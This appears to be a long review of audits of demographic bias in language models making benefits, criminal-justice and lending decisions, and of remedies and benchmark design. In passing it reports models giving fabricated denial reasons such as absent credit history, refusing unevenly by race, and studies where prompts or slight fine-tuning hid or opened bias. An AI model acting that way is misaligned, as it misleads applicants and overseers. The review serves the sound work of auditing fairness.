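Eligibility for a public benefit usually has a right answer, because the law lists the conditions. Kearney and colleagues tested whether a model's answer depends on who is asking. They took 8,011 real chatbot conversations by 1,396 people who had reported their gender, ethnicity, age and other details. To the end of each conversation they added each of the same 100 questions about 50 US benefits, as that person's next message. Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B had to answer "yes" or "no".

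The questions included the relevant facts and never varied, so any difference between groups had to come from the earlier conversation. Kearney and colleagues measured these differences as *sensitivity* and *bias*. Sensitivity is the share of questions on which a group's answers differ significantly from those of a reference group, in either direction. Bias is a consistent difference in one direction across all the questions.

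Suppose that on 20 of 100 questions, a model tells women more often than men that they qualify, and on 20 others it tells them so less often. Its sensitivity is 40%, but if the differences are of equal size, they cancel out and its bias is zero. Women who ask about one of the second 20 benefits still get less encouraging advice, so a low bias score does not rule out a disparity for a particular benefit.

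Both models were sensitive to the user's gender and ethnicity in all five areas of the study, which were benefits, medical, legal, political and salary questions. Qwen was much more sensitive than Llama on benefits. Some of this sensitivity is chance, since about five in 100 questions would show a significant difference at the 5% level even if the model ignored the user's identity.

The clearest bias on benefits was by gender. Both models less often told women and non-binary people that they were eligible than they told men. The difference was small, apparently no more than about 0.05 on the log-odds scale. A difference of 0.05 would lower a 50% chance of a "yes" to about 48.8%, or one fewer "yes" for every 80 people.

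The study measured whether answers were consistent, not whether they were correct. By design, the right answer was "eligible" for half the questions and "not eligible" for the other half. Women may therefore have received more wrong "not eligible" answers, which could stop them from claiming money they were owed, or fewer wrong "eligible" answers. The researchers could check which happened using the answers they already have. A benefits office running its own test should report the two kinds of error separately.

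The conversations are a more natural cue to a user's group than most, but they differ in more than writing style. Men and women may have discussed different subjects, and some users may have stated their gender or ethnicity. The results by ethnicity are even harder to apply to the United States because most of the Black participants came from Africa.

*A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) proposes measuring whether a chatbot works equally well for people who write in different dialects. The researchers tried the method on Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant. The method would suit a benefits chatbot well, because its answers could be checked against official rules. None of the studies here tested an agency's own eligibility or appeals system, such as Nevada's.

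### Dialect, verdicts and emergency calls

The best-known test of language models and criminal sentences appears in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, which Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024. The researchers gave models tweets from an imaginary defendant, written in either African American Vernacular English (AAVE) or standard American English, and asked for a judgment. The models tended to sentence AAVE speakers more severely, according to a summary by Kearney and colleagues.

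The test can be run without knowing the correct verdict, because a tweet unrelated to the crime should not affect the sentence. Lukk also notes that the same models expressed positive attitudes when asked openly about African Americans. Training on human feedback, which companies use to make models more helpful and less offensive, appeared to widen the difference between these open attitudes and the hidden ones.

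The later dialect studies described above do not directly replicate this one, because they had models rate tweets or give advice. Their results were mixed. Kearney and colleagues also object that dialect tests often present the text in unnatural ways. The 2024 result is a good reason to test how a model handles witness statements and defendants' letters, but it can't show what a current model would recommend.

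*Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) tested eleven newer models on deciding how urgently police should respond to a call. It used 15 pairs of scenarios covering three demographic categories, in two languages. Bias was concentrated in calls where the correct priority was unclear. Within a demographic category, the direction of the bias could reverse between the two languages.

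Fifteen pairs are too few to describe how any one model treats a group, and a single unusual scenario could produce a reversal. The finding about unclear calls is more convincing because it matches the mortgage audits, where gaps were larger among weaker applications.

### Predicting who will be arrested again

Some American courts use risk scores to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models* (Mallari, Adebayo and colleagues, 2024) compared three language models with COMPAS, a commercial risk score, and with members of the public, using records of 1,000 defendants from Broward County, Florida. GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 90B and Mistral NeMo received a short description of each defendant's age, gender, charge and criminal record, and predicted whether that person would offend again within two years. The researchers ran the test with and without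 the defendant's race.

Police rearrested 47.6% of the defendants within two years. The public's majority vote and COMPAS predicted reoffending at about that rate, but all three language models predicted it more often. The best model came close to COMPAS in accuracy. The three models' predictions matched the public's 83% to 87% of the time but those of COMPAS only 60% to 67%, so the models seem to have made their predictions more like ordinary people than like COMPAS.

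Which group fared worst depends on the measure. The models predicted reoffending for Black defendants nearly 50% more often than for white or Hispanic defendants, so Black defendants fared worst on raw prediction rates. But Black defendants were also rearrested more often, and the models overstated their rate less than they did for the other two groups. When predictions were compared with outcomes, Hispanic defendants fared worst because the models overstated their rate the most.

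The outcome data are also unreliable because they record arrests rather than crimes. If police patrol one group's neighbourhoods more heavily, a model that seems to overestimate that group's risk only slightly may be overestimating it much more.

In another experiment, adding a photograph of the defendant changed the predictions of GPT-4o and Llama, and in most cases they predicted fewer reoffenders. A blank placeholder image had a similar effect, so much of the apparent effect of appearance was instability in the models' predictions for individual defendants.

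Telling the models that discrimination was illegal and that they should ignore protected characteristics also had mixed effects. It often helped GPT-4o, but it made Llama predict reoffending far less often and reduced its accuracy. Refusals became more common, and were more frequent for Black and Hispanic defendants than for white ones. The researchers, who tested models from 2024, conclude that such models are the wrong tool for this task.

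### Removing race from police reports

Since 2025, California law has required prosecutors to decide initially whether to charge someone based on a report without names, stated race or skin colour. Half of the state's 58 counties use a free tool called bc2 to remove these details. It relies on OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1, and prosecutors used it for at least 119,030 cases in 2025, according to Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*. The three researchers developed the tool.

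The researchers tested bc2 on 1,067 police reports from across the country. A stronger model, GPT-5.5, searched the edited reports for anything bc2 missed, and people checked a sample of its judgments so the researchers could correct for its errors. In 3.3% of reports, bc2 left in at least one detail that the law requires removing. This is a strict standard, since one missed name in a long report counts as a failure. Prosecutors' offices reported incomplete removal in only 0.7% of cases, but they may not have looked as hard.

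The tool also removes addresses, hairstyles and similar clues, although the law does not require it to. When those clues are counted too, bc2 missed something in 6.7% of reports. The first version missed something in 30%, partly because it overlooked police abbreviations such as "B/M" for a Black man. The researchers found and fixed such errors using the same reports, so the error rate on new reports may be somewhat higher.

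Even a perfectly edited report can reveal a suspect's race. To measure this, the researchers had xAI's Grok 4.3 rate 1,445 reports for many kinds of clue, such as names, places and ways of speaking. They then used statistical models to predict from those ratings whether the suspect was white. The table shows how often each statistical model would correctly identify the non-white suspect in a random pair of one white and one non-white suspect from the same county, compared with 50% for guessing.

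| Clues available | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Everything in the report | 82% |
| What remains under the state's rules | 70% |
| What remains under bc2's stricter rules | 63% |
| Only the alleged offence, the county's make-up and a few basic features | 53% |

The state's rules leave about 17 points more information about race than the minimum in the last row, and this excess is avoidable. The stricter rules remove about 7.5 of those points, or 43%. Walia and colleagues therefore recommend that California also require removing locations and more physical details.

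The figures in the table assume that the software removes every clue it is supposed to, but it misses a few. An experienced local prosecutor might also guess better or worse than a statistical model trained on 1,445 reports from 36 states. Some clues have to stay because a victim's exact words may be important evidence, even if they are in AAVE.

Hiding race can reduce the effect of racial cues, but it doesn't remove racial differences in what the files contain. If police stop Black residents more often for minor drug offences, the edited reports will still contain more such cases against Black suspects. A prosecutor's office would have to record each suspect's race separately and compare charging rates afterwards to find the remaining gap.

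The validation measured what prosecutors could see and did not cover their charging decisions. Walia and colleagues have recently completed a randomised trial of how blinding affects those decisions, but this paper does not include the results. They also say blinding could backfire in a county where most suspects come from one disadvantaged group, because prosecutors might assume that every suspect whose identity is hidden belongs to that group and treat them all more harshly.

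## Reducing a gap once it is found

A test that finds a gap doesn't show what to change. A lender could reword the prompt, remove names from the files, switch to another model or move the cut-off, and any of these could make the decisions less accurate.

1. *Confirm the gap* on new cases. If it was the largest of 20 comparisons, luck probably inflated it, and it will tend to shrink.
2. *Find the source*, which may be the model, the prompt, an input document, the threshold or the human reviewer.
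3. *List alternatives*, starting with the cheap ones.
4. *Compare them* on both accuracy and the gap, using the same cases for each.
5. *Test the chosen version again* with the design that found the gap, on cases that played no part in the choice.

To find the source of a gap, the tester changes one part of the system at a time. Sending the same prompt to a different model shows whether the original model causes the gap, and removing one document shows how much that document contributes. Comparing the gap in scores with the gap in decisions shows how much the cut-off adds.

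To check the reviewers, the tester compares the model's drafts with the final rulings. Suppose the drafts of an appeals tool favour 60% of group A's claimants and 55% of group B's, while the final rulings favour 60% and 50%. Half of the 10-point gap arises during review, and a new prompt may not reduce that half.

### Telling the model not to discriminate

The simplest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt. Bowen and colleagues repeated their mortgage test on GPT-4 Turbo with the words "You should use no bias in making this decision" before each question. The 8.5-point approval gap between Black and white applicants disappeared, and the gap in interest rates fell from 35 basis points to 14. At a credit score of 654, where the rate gap had been 47 basis points, their estimates imply a new gap of about 17.

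The sentence also lowered white applicants' rates by 11 basis points and made those rates depend slightly less on credit scores. A lender would need to check that the new rates still covered its losses.

A more legalistic instruction, to comply with "the Fair Lending Act and ECOA", removed only about 70% of the approval gap and 30% of the rate gap. (No federal statute is called the Fair Lending Act, which may not have helped.)

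Agarwal and colleagues had much less success with the four small models in their neighbourhood test. They tried three instructions: one reminded the models to be fair and follow ECOA, one told them to ignore the neighbourhood's make-up, and one told them to act as a fair lending examiner. The table shows how many percentage points more often each model denied the minority-tract version under the plain prompt and under the last two instructions.

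| Model | Plain prompt | Told to ignore the neighbourhood | Given the examiner role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.0 | 5.6 | 14.1 |
| Llama Open Finance 8B | 8.8 | 8.2 | 9.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.1 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.6 | near 0 | 1.8 |

The ECOA reminder raised Qwen's gap from 4.1 to 6.8 points, the largest increase in the study.

The instructions also affected the reasons the models gave for denial. With the plain prompt, the models gave the vague reason "other" significantly more often for minority tracts in 20 of 60 combinations of model, state and racial group. That number rose to 35 with the ECOA reminder and to 29 with the examiner role.

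Qwen's answers for Black tracts in Illinois show how this could mislead a lender. With the ECOA reminder, Qwen gave fewer reasons for the minority-tract version than for the white-tract version (4.39 against 5.21), which looks like an improvement. But it cited "other" in 68% of minority-tract denials and 42% of white-tract denials, a wider gap than without the reminder. Llama 3.1 began citing credit history more often for minority tracts under all three instructions, although the files contained no credit history.

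Several differences between the two studies could explain the conflicting results:

- GPT-4 Turbo is a far larger model than any of the four.
- Bowen and colleagues stated the applicant's race, which a model can easily connect with the word "bias". A tract's minority percentage is less obvious.
- They put the instruction right before each question, while Agarwal and colleagues put it in the system message, where their generic chat format may have weakened it.
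- Their files included a credit score, so the model had more to go on once it ignored race.

Nobody has tested these explanations separately, but changing the wording affected the results in both studies. Agarwal and colleagues also suggest that explicit instructions may draw a model's attention to demographics without stopping it from using them. That fits the result for the examiner role, but not for the instruction to ignore the neighbourhood, which mentioned demographics just as plainly and more than halved Llama 3.1's gap.

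Cook and Kazinnik worry that prompts may hide a model's bias without removing it. This matters little to an applicant as long as the gap stays closed, but it may reopen. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* found that some prompt changes that never mentioned race could open a large gap in a model that had shown none. Finding those prompts took a deliberate search, so an ordinary edit is much less likely to have this effect, but the risk is still a good reason to repeat the test after every edit.

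### Changing what the model reads

Deleting a fact is more reliable than telling a model to ignore it. In the neighbourhood test, the two versions of each application differed only in two lines about the tract. The researchers ran the models without randomness, so deleting those lines would have reduced every gap in the table to zero. A lender has no obvious need for a tract's minority share when it decides on a loan.

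Names are fairly easy to remove, since software can replace them with a case number. Addresses are harder because they help determine what a property is worth. Letters and transcripts can contain cues in almost any sentence, and even the purpose-built tool that California prosecutors use misses some. Removing cues also does not reduce the file effect.

If the cue is the way a person writes, a model can first rewrite every text in one standard style. Priest tested this on 500 of the financial complaints, each in 36 versions. GPT-4o-mini rewrote every version in a plain, neutral and polite style, with the events in chronological order, and then chose a remedy.

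On the three-step scale of remedies, GPT-4o-mini's education gap fell by 94% and its socioeconomic gap by 87%. Both gaps shrank less in the share of complaints awarded money, which probably matters more to the people complaining. On that measure, the education gap fell by roughly three quarters, from 0.63 to 0.14 percentage points, and the socioeconomic gap by roughly half, from 0.80 to 0.42. None of the remaining gaps was statistically distinguishable from zero. A later check on 100 complaints was too small to confirm the improvement.

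The same rewritten texts reversed two of the gaps in Jev, the system that returns probabilities. Jev had slightly favoured the styles of older and college-educated people, and after the rewriting it favoured those of younger and less educated people by nearly as much. So a remedy that works for one model can create a new disparity in another.

Rewriting also did not clearly make individual decisions more stable. According to Priest, it removes the pattern linked to the group but not the model's sensitivity to phrasing, because a rewrite is itself a new wording. When decisions were averaged over three standard styles, GPT-4o-mini gave two versions of the same complaint different monetary decisions 3.6% of the time instead of 4.1%. That difference could be chance, and averaging costs three times as much. Averaging also brought Jev's gaps back to almost exactly zero.

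The rewriting did limited damage to the content. Both systems responded to important facts about as strongly as before, though in 6.5% of the rewritten texts at least one of two checking models flagged a change that could affect the remedy. The rewrites were also more formal and less emotional. Distress can be a sign that a customer is vulnerable, so Priest recommends keeping the original text for the record and for human reviewers.

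### Changing the model, or giving it less to decide

An institution that runs an open model on its own computers can also alter the model's internal calculations. Using "control vectors", Cook and Kazinnik found the direction in which race shifts the numbers inside the model and shifted them the opposite way while the model processed an application. This reduced the average gap in loan terms between Black and white applicants by about a third, and by up to 70% in the most biased cases, without harming the model's overall performance.

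That average reduction is smaller than the one Bowen and colleagues achieved in the interest-rate gap by adding one sentence to the prompt, though the two studies used different models. A lender that rents access to a closed model also cannot use control vectors.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on selected examples. The evidence from mortgage audits is discouraging but indirect, because none of them trained a model specifically to close a gap. Llama Open Finance, the version of Llama 3.1 with extra financial training, still had a large denial gap. It also cited insufficient cash in 35% of denials for Hispanic tracts in New York and 18% for the matching white tracts, whereas Agarwal and colleagues found no significant difference in that reason for the original Llama. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* showed that a very small amount of fine-tuning can create a gap, so a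 lender should retest after further training for any purpose.

A more conservative design uses the language model only to extract facts and leaves the decision to a fixed scoring rule. From a loan applicant's letter, the model might record that she missed two payments in March, that she was in hospital and that she enclosed a discharge note. The rule then awards points for each fact. A reviewer can check every entry against the letter and would notice an invented credit problem because nothing in the file supports it.

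This design can still produce a gap. If the model overlooks explanations more often in letters by people writing in a second language, the scoring rule will more often treat those people as if they had none. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* notes that bias may carry through such hybrid systems but does not measure it. A tester could measure it by comparing the facts extracted from matched letters and counting the omissions for each group.

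### How lenders search for a less discriminatory alternative

Lenders have looked for less discriminatory alternatives to conventional scoring models for years, mostly out of public view. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors about how lenders do this. The most common method is "drop-one" analysis. The lender removes one input, retrains the model, records its accuracy and the gap between groups, and repeats this for every input. If removing time at current address, for example, shrinks the gap and barely affects accuracy, the lender can leave it out.

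Several people in the interviews said that removing inputs no longer works well for complex models. One likely reason is that the remaining inputs can together supply much of the removed information. A few firms search more thoroughly by building thousands of models with different inputs and settings. They keep those that perform within 1% or 2% of the original and choose the one with the smallest gap.

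The law doesn't specify how much accuracy a lender must give up. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) describes three standards that lenders use in practice. An alternative model may qualify if its performance is within one or two percentage points of the current model's, within the current model's confidence interval, or better than that of an earlier version the lender was once content to use.

Some lenders won't accept any loss in a model's performance to reduce a disparity. One interviewee complained that firms let performance slip by 2.5% or 5% before retraining a model, yet reject a loss of that size when it would reduce a disparity. The complaint is fair, because firms that already accept such a loss for convenience can't easily justify rejecting it when it would make the model fairer. Business executives usually make the final choice, and the fair lending team only advises them.

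A lender that rents a language model can't retrain it, so it has to look for a less discriminatory option in other ways. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) distinguishes a "vertical" search within one type of model from a "horizontal" search across types. This lender can search horizontally by trying other vendors' models, and vertically by varying the prompt, the fields in the file, the form of the answer and the cut-off. The vendor may have little reason to help, since fair lending law covers lenders but, as Black and colleagues note, not companies that sell credit scores.

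Trying a new prompt takes minutes, so a lender can easily test many and pick one that looks good by chance. Suppose a lender tests 50 prompts that all have a true gap of 3 points, and each measurement has a standard error of 1 point. If the errors are independent, the best-looking prompt will show a gap of only about 0.75 points on average. If the lender uses the same files each time, the errors will be partly correlated, which weakens the effect but doesn't remove it, so the final test still needs new cases.

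### Three candidates compared

Suppose the mortgage lender from the earlier examples compares three systems on 1,000 applications from each group. Experienced underwriters reviewed the same files without seeing the applicants' names or the systems' decisions, and approved 620 people from group A and 560 from group B. Accuracy is the share of a system's decisions that match the underwriters' decisions. "Wrongly refused" is the share of people the underwriters approved but the system refused.

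| System | Accuracy | Approved, A | Approved, B | Adverse impact ratio | Wrongly refused, A | Wrongly refused, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current prompt | 86.0% | 620 | 480 | 0.77 | 9.7% | 21.4% |
| Anti-bias instruction added | 86.5% | 620 | 500 | 0.81 | 9.7% | 18.8% |
| Model extracts facts, fixed rule decides | 85.5% | 620 | 540 | 0.87 | 12.9% | 13.4% |

A matched-pair test with names finds a 2-point gap in the current system and none in the other two. The anti-bias instruction has therefore removed the cue effect, but a file effect of 12 points remains. The version with this instruction is more accurate and has a smaller gap than the current one, so the lender has no good reason to keep the current prompt.

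The extraction system is a harder choice. It is half a point less accurate than the current system, a loss that the first two standards above allow but a no-loss policy does not. It wrongly refuses 45 fewer people from group B than the current system, but 20 more from group A. It also approves 135 people whom the underwriters would refuse, compared with 100 now. Whether that increase is acceptable depends on what a bad loan costs the lender and the borrower, which the accuracy figure doesn't show.

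Under the confidence interval standard, whether an alternative qualifies depends on the size of the test. The extraction system qualifies with 2,000 files, when the interval around the current system's accuracy is about ±1.5 points, but it would fail with 200,000 files, when the interval would be ±0.15 points. A lender could rule out nearly every alternative by running a bigger test, so a tolerance based on business costs makes more sense.

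### Is choosing by group outcomes itself discrimination?

A lender that picks the third system because it gives loans to more people from group B has taken group membership into account. Critics can call this disparate treatment of the 20 extra people from group A whom the new system wrongly refuses. *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) gives this objection some support. In that case, the Supreme Court ruled against a city that threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done much better than Black candidates. The Court held that the city needed strong evidence that keeping the results would have exposed it to liability for disparate impact.

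Many lenders have organised their work around this worry. In the firms that Black and colleagues studied, the people who build models usually can't see applicants' race, and often can't see the results of the disparity tests either. One engineer said developers were told to change a model without learning what was wrong with it. Another firm gives developers an automatic bias estimate but limits how often they can run it, because 150 rounds of adjustment could amount to using the demographic data indirectly.

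One reply is that every candidate system applies the same rule to everyone and never receives the applicant's race. The lender uses group data only to choose among finished systems. Several engineers interviewed by Black and colleagues were comfortable with that, and one said the firm's legal and compliance staff had approved it. *Ricci* does not rule this out either, because the Court objected to discarding results after people had taken the exam and said that employers may consider how to make a test fair while designing it. Comparing systems on old files before using them on new applicants is closer to designing a test than to discarding its results.

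Another reply is that disparate-impact law itself requires the comparison, because nobody can tell whether an alternative is less discriminatory without looking at outcomes by group. This argument works for a mortgage lender, which the Fair Housing Act still covers, but it is weaker for a car lender now that Regulation B no longer recognises disparate impact. One lawyer told Black and colleagues that testing without a legal duty can even add to a firm's legal risk.

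The objection applies more strongly to some remedies in this section than to others. Deleting a name or telling a model to ignore race makes treatment more equal, so it needs little defence. Setting separate cut-offs for each group would plainly be disparate treatment. Control vectors fall somewhere between, because designers build them from racial contrasts but can apply the same correction to every applicant.

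Choosing among race-blind systems seems defensible if the chosen system serves the lender's purpose about as well as the others. The hardest approach to defend is adjusting a system until approval rates match across groups, regardless of accuracy. Before anyone sees the results by group, the lender can guard against this by writing down which systems it will compare and how much loss of accuracy it will accept.

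## What a benchmark for one kind of decision would need

The published audits of lending, housing and benefits each used their own cases and prompts, so nobody can fairly compare an 8-point gap in one with a 12-point gap in another. A benchmark would fix the cases and scoring for each kind of decision. No benchmark published by late 2026 seems to have everything needed, though several have parts of it.

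### The specification

A reader can judge a proposed benchmark by looking for nine features.

1. *One named decision, with its legal criteria.* "Benefits" is too broad. "Whether a Texas household qualifies for food assistance under the October 2026 rules, and for how much" is about right. The state matters because Texas has asset limits for all applicants to the programme and California has none for most people, an example quoted by Willison (2025), in *Exploring Promptfoo via Dave Guarino’s SNAP evals*.
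2. *Cases from the population served.* These are real files, or invented ones with the same mix of incomes, households and writing. *The Vocabulary Gap Is an Equity Gap* (2026) found that search tools for benefits can look reliable when testers use the agency's language, yet fail on the plain wording that applicants type.
3. *Reference answers with a stated source.* For each case, the designer records who or what supplied the right answer, and under which version of the rules.
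4. *Several group cues*, with separate results for each.
5. *A matched-pair part and an outcome part.* The pairs may change only traits that leave the right answer the same.
6. *Reasons and amounts as well as yes or no.* A model can refuse two groups equally often and still give one of them vaguer reasons or less money.
7. *Results by group and by combination of groups*, such as Black women, with counts, margins of error and missing answers.
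8. *Controls.* These include repeated text, neutral rewording and a changed fact that ought to change the decision. The designer also tests the scoring software on answers known to be right or wrong.
9. *Hidden cases, renewed over time*, so that developers can't train on them.

### Where the right answers come from

The outcome part depends on the reference answers, and badly chosen ones can make a discriminatory model score higher than a fair one. Suppose 100 equally creditworthy people from each of two groups apply for mortgages, and a lender's staff approved 70 from group A and 60 from group B. If the benchmark treats those decisions as correct, a model that copies them scores 100%, while a model that also approves the 10 people wrongly refused in group B scores 95%.

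Repayment records avoid this problem, but they exist only for people who got a loan, and a high interest rate can itself cause a default. A better reference for mortgages is probably a panel of underwriters who decide each file without seeing any sign of the applicant's group. The underwriters may share the lender's old habits, so the benchmark should also include how often they disagree and how their approvals compare with repayment records, where those exist.

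A landlord's written criteria determine whether a rental applicant qualifies, but not whether the criteria themselves are justified. A rule that ignores housing vouchers would give a clear reference answer for every voucher holder, but many of those answers would be hard to defend. The benchmark could therefore score a model against the criteria and, separately, against whether the tenant could pay their own share of the rent.

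Criminal justice has the weakest reference outcomes. Rearrest is an imperfect measure of reoffending because it also depends on whom the police watch. Defendants jailed until trial had no opportunity to reoffend outside, so their records can't show what they would have done if released. Courts record missed hearings more reliably, and a benchmark could use those to test only predictions of whether someone will return to court. It would then have no score for dangerousness, but that seems better than including a misleading score.

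Benefit rules can provide checkable answers for a benchmark, but only if the reference answers apply the rules correctly. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) audited nine public benchmarks that test whether models apply written rules, and found mistakes in both the answers and the scoring. In one tax case, the instructions required replacing a negative result with zero. The benchmark's program skipped that step, so its reference answer was a $387 refund when the taxpayer owed $703. Restoring the step changed 27 of 300 reference answers.

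Scoring errors had a larger effect. On a set of 96 tax questions, the scorer deleted decimal points, so it read $259,487.13 as nearly $26 million. Correcting this raised the share of accepted answers by more than 80 percentage points for each of three models. In another benchmark, Xiao and Cai found 279 groups of identical cases with conflicting labels, so no model that gave identical cases the same answer could get them all right.

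Designers can catch many such errors by having two experts answer each case and a program calculate the answer independently. A language model can draft the program, but complex policies still needed human oversight in experiments that Digital Government Hub published on food-assistance and Medicaid rules. Every correction should produce a new numbered version of the benchmark, since scores from different versions may not be comparable.

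### Privacy, and the advantage of HMDA data

Mortgage decisions are the easiest of these to test because lenders have to report applicants' race and sex in the HMDA data, which anyone can download. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) used this data as a ready-made fairness dataset and reported adverse impact ratios of 0.90 by race and 0.96 by sex for a simple statistical model. Landlords don't have to report similar data, so nobody outside the industry has a national record of who applied for a flat and was refused.

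Public data on food assistance could support part of such a benchmark. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP, formerly food stamps) helps low-income households in the United States buy food. States re-check a random sample of cases each month, and the US Department of Agriculture publishes much of the resulting data. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) describes how state auditors re-examine each file, interview the household again and work out the correct benefit. The published data leave out households found to be ineligible, so they can't be used to test whether a model would wrongly approve such households.

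Detailed files also create a privacy problem. The review form from FNS, the federal agency that runs SNAP, has fields for each person's age, sex, race, citizenship and education, plus income sources and the household's ZIP code. In a small town, a few of those details could identify a family. Rounding the numbers is risky because a $20 change in income can move a household across an eligibility limit and make the reference answer wrong.

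Designers can publish invented cases instead, as Lukk did for *FairFund-Bench* after studying real fundraising campaigns, and release only summary figures about the originals. Or the agency can keep real cases on its own computers and have vendors run their systems there. Invented cases suit the matched-pair part, but the outcome part needs real ones, because an invented pool contains only the group differences its designer thought to include.

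### FairFund-Bench

*FairFund-Bench* tests how models respond to people who ask for money. Lukk wrote 15 scenarios about medical bills, rent and education, each in five versions that differ in how they explain the need: no explanation, an outside cause such as a layoff, a voluntary choice such as quitting a job, a stigmatised cause such as drinking, and the same stigmatised cause followed by treatment. Lukk then varied the names to signal one of four racial groups and one of two genders, which made 600 requests.

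Fourteen models each rated single requests from 1 to 5, ranked requests in sets of two to five, and divided money among the people in each set. In the obvious sets, the requests differed in only one trait, while in the disguised sets the stories differed too.

The models' small racial preferences changed direction between rating and ranking. Disguising the test widened the racial gap in the sums they awarded and raised the average gender gap from $25 to $102. The reason for the need affected the amount far more. People whose need had an outside cause got $469 more than those whose need came from a voluntary choice, who got $691 more than those with a stigmatised cause. Mentioning treatment raised the amount by $795.

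The benchmark condenses all this into four scores:

| Score | Range across the 14 models | Better direction on the leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic bias, in standard deviations | 0.03–0.08 | Lower |
| Agreement with public views of who deserves help | 0.46–1.33 | Higher |
| Consistency across rating, ranking and dividing money | 0.74–0.88 | Higher |
| Consistency between obvious and disguised tests | 0.85–0.95 | Higher |

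The bias score hardly helps anyone choose between models, because seven of them tie for the lowest score. It also understates the gaps in disguised tests, because it combines those tests with obvious ones. The last score compares the change in the gaps with the much larger differences between stories, so it looks reassuring even though the racial gap more than tripled.

*FairFund-Bench* meets the specification best on controls and variety of formats. It has no legal criteria, and its only reference is a pattern from public opinion surveys, which Lukk warns is not a theory of justice. An office whose rules disregard fault should want the second score near zero, although the leaderboard ranks models higher for a high one. The benchmark indicates group membership only through names, has no yes-or-no decisions and publishes all its cases. Every group has the same needs by design, so the benchmark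 has no outcome part.

### Predicting a decision and making one

Asking a model who is *likely* to get a flat is different from asking who *should* get it. An accurate prediction may have to reflect existing discrimination, but a fair decision should not repeat it. Bhargava and colleagues built the Normative–Descriptive Calibration Benchmark to measure this difference. Each model answered both questions for each of their 697 scenarios about equally qualified pairs.

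The main score is a subtraction:

separation = share of equal verdicts when deciding − share of equal verdicts when predicting

A model that treats the pair equally in 80% of decisions and 25% of predictions scores 0.55. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.55, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.52. In scenarios where the pair differed by race, Opus gave unequal verdicts in 82% of its predictions and 32% of its decisions.

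GPT-5.5 scored −0.14 because it nearly always predicted equal treatment, even where discrimination is well documented. Its score rose to 0.02 without the instruction to select one candidate. A model can therefore score low because it treats people equally whatever the question, and a landlord would probably not consider that a fault.

A benchmark has to use the institution's exact question, because small changes in wording can change the results. Removing a single word such as "should" or "likely" from a simplified prompt shifted some models' average separation by as much as 0.46. A lender that asks "Would our underwriters approve this person?" is requesting a prediction, which may lead the model to reproduce the underwriters' past bias, whereas one that asks "Does this person meet our criteria?" is requesting a decision.

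This benchmark's reference answer is equal treatment, which Bhargava and colleagues acknowledge is contested. Some theories of justice would favour the disadvantaged candidate when two people are equally qualified. Equal treatment is easier for a lender to defend under current US law, but it doesn't determine the right answer when candidates' files differ. Like *FairFund-Bench*, the benchmark has no outcome part.

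### Tests for benefits and tenancies

The benefits benchmarks, by contrast, have good reference answers but little or nothing on group gaps. Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) has 459 questions about SNAP, 230 of them reserved for testing. Each question has about seven criteria that policy experts checked. As of October 12, the top model, Claude Opus 5, met 76.9% of the criteria. In the original study, models averaged 28% when they had to answer immediately and 58% when they could search the web and ask follow-up questions.

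The published results cover topics, stages of the process and types of state administration, but not clients' race, sex or way of writing. Comparing groups would also require a more accurate grading model. The current one agreed with experts on only 81% of a sample of criteria, and if it makes more mistakes on answers to one group, it could create a gap between groups or hide one.

Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, built 770 multiple-choice questions from common SNAP errors, and two quality-control auditors confirmed each answer. Their dataset, *SNAP scenarios*, marks which client traits a tester can change without changing the right answer, which a matched-pair test needs. For example, an older client on Social Security can deduct the cost of travel to a medical appointment, but a younger client without a disability can't, so the correct answers for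 the two clients differ.

The problem is common in benefits. *Program Synthesis Dialog Agents for Interactive Decision-Making* (Toles, Balwani and colleagues, 2025) covers 82 programmes in New York City, 53 of which depend on age. A short program written for each one calculates who qualifies, so the reference answers are easy to inspect. But the "representative" set has only 25 households, and each characteristic was drawn separately. In real households, income, household size and housing are correlated in ways that differ between groups, so independent draws would erase much of the file effect that an outcome test is meant to find.

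Tenant screening seems to have no dedicated benchmark. Chupilkin used one strong application with fixed facts. *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023) included a more useful borderline case, a schoolteacher with a good profile but a low income who wants a two-bedroom flat. Its templates have blanks for age, race and gender, so they could supply matched pairs, but a tenancy benchmark would still need real applicant pools and landlords' criteria.

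### Letting models write the questions

Language models can write test cases far faster than people. The 2023 study used a model to rewrite its templates in other styles, including one with spelling mistakes and one with coded language about the "ideal" tenant. Gosciak and colleagues generated more than 3,400 questions and had auditors choose and edit the realistic ones.

Staab, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs*, went further and searched for questions that provoke bias. One model writes a question with a blank for the user's sex, race or religion, another answers each version three times, and a third scores the differences. The program keeps the questions that score best, rewrites others and tries new topics. The score is:

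bias × (6 − relevance)/5 × (6 − acknowledgement)/5 × (1 − refusal/2)

Bias, relevance and acknowledgement are scored from 1 to 5, and refusal is 0 or 1. Relevance is high if the user's group should affect the answer, and acknowledgement is high if the model openly discusses the bias. Suppose the answers score 4 for bias, 1 for relevance and 2 for acknowledgement. The combined score is 4 × 1 × 0.8 = 3.2, above the 1.8 needed to keep the question. If the answers differed because the model refused to answer one group, the combined score would halve to 1.6 and the question would be dropped.

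The researchers removed poor questions by hand, which left 407. Building the set cost about $150 for each trait. In one answer, Grok 4 proposed a 40% share of a new company for a male co-founder and an equal 33% for a female one. More than 65% of the questions about sex drew a biased answer from at least one of nine models. Replacing explicit labels with names lowered the scores by about 40%.

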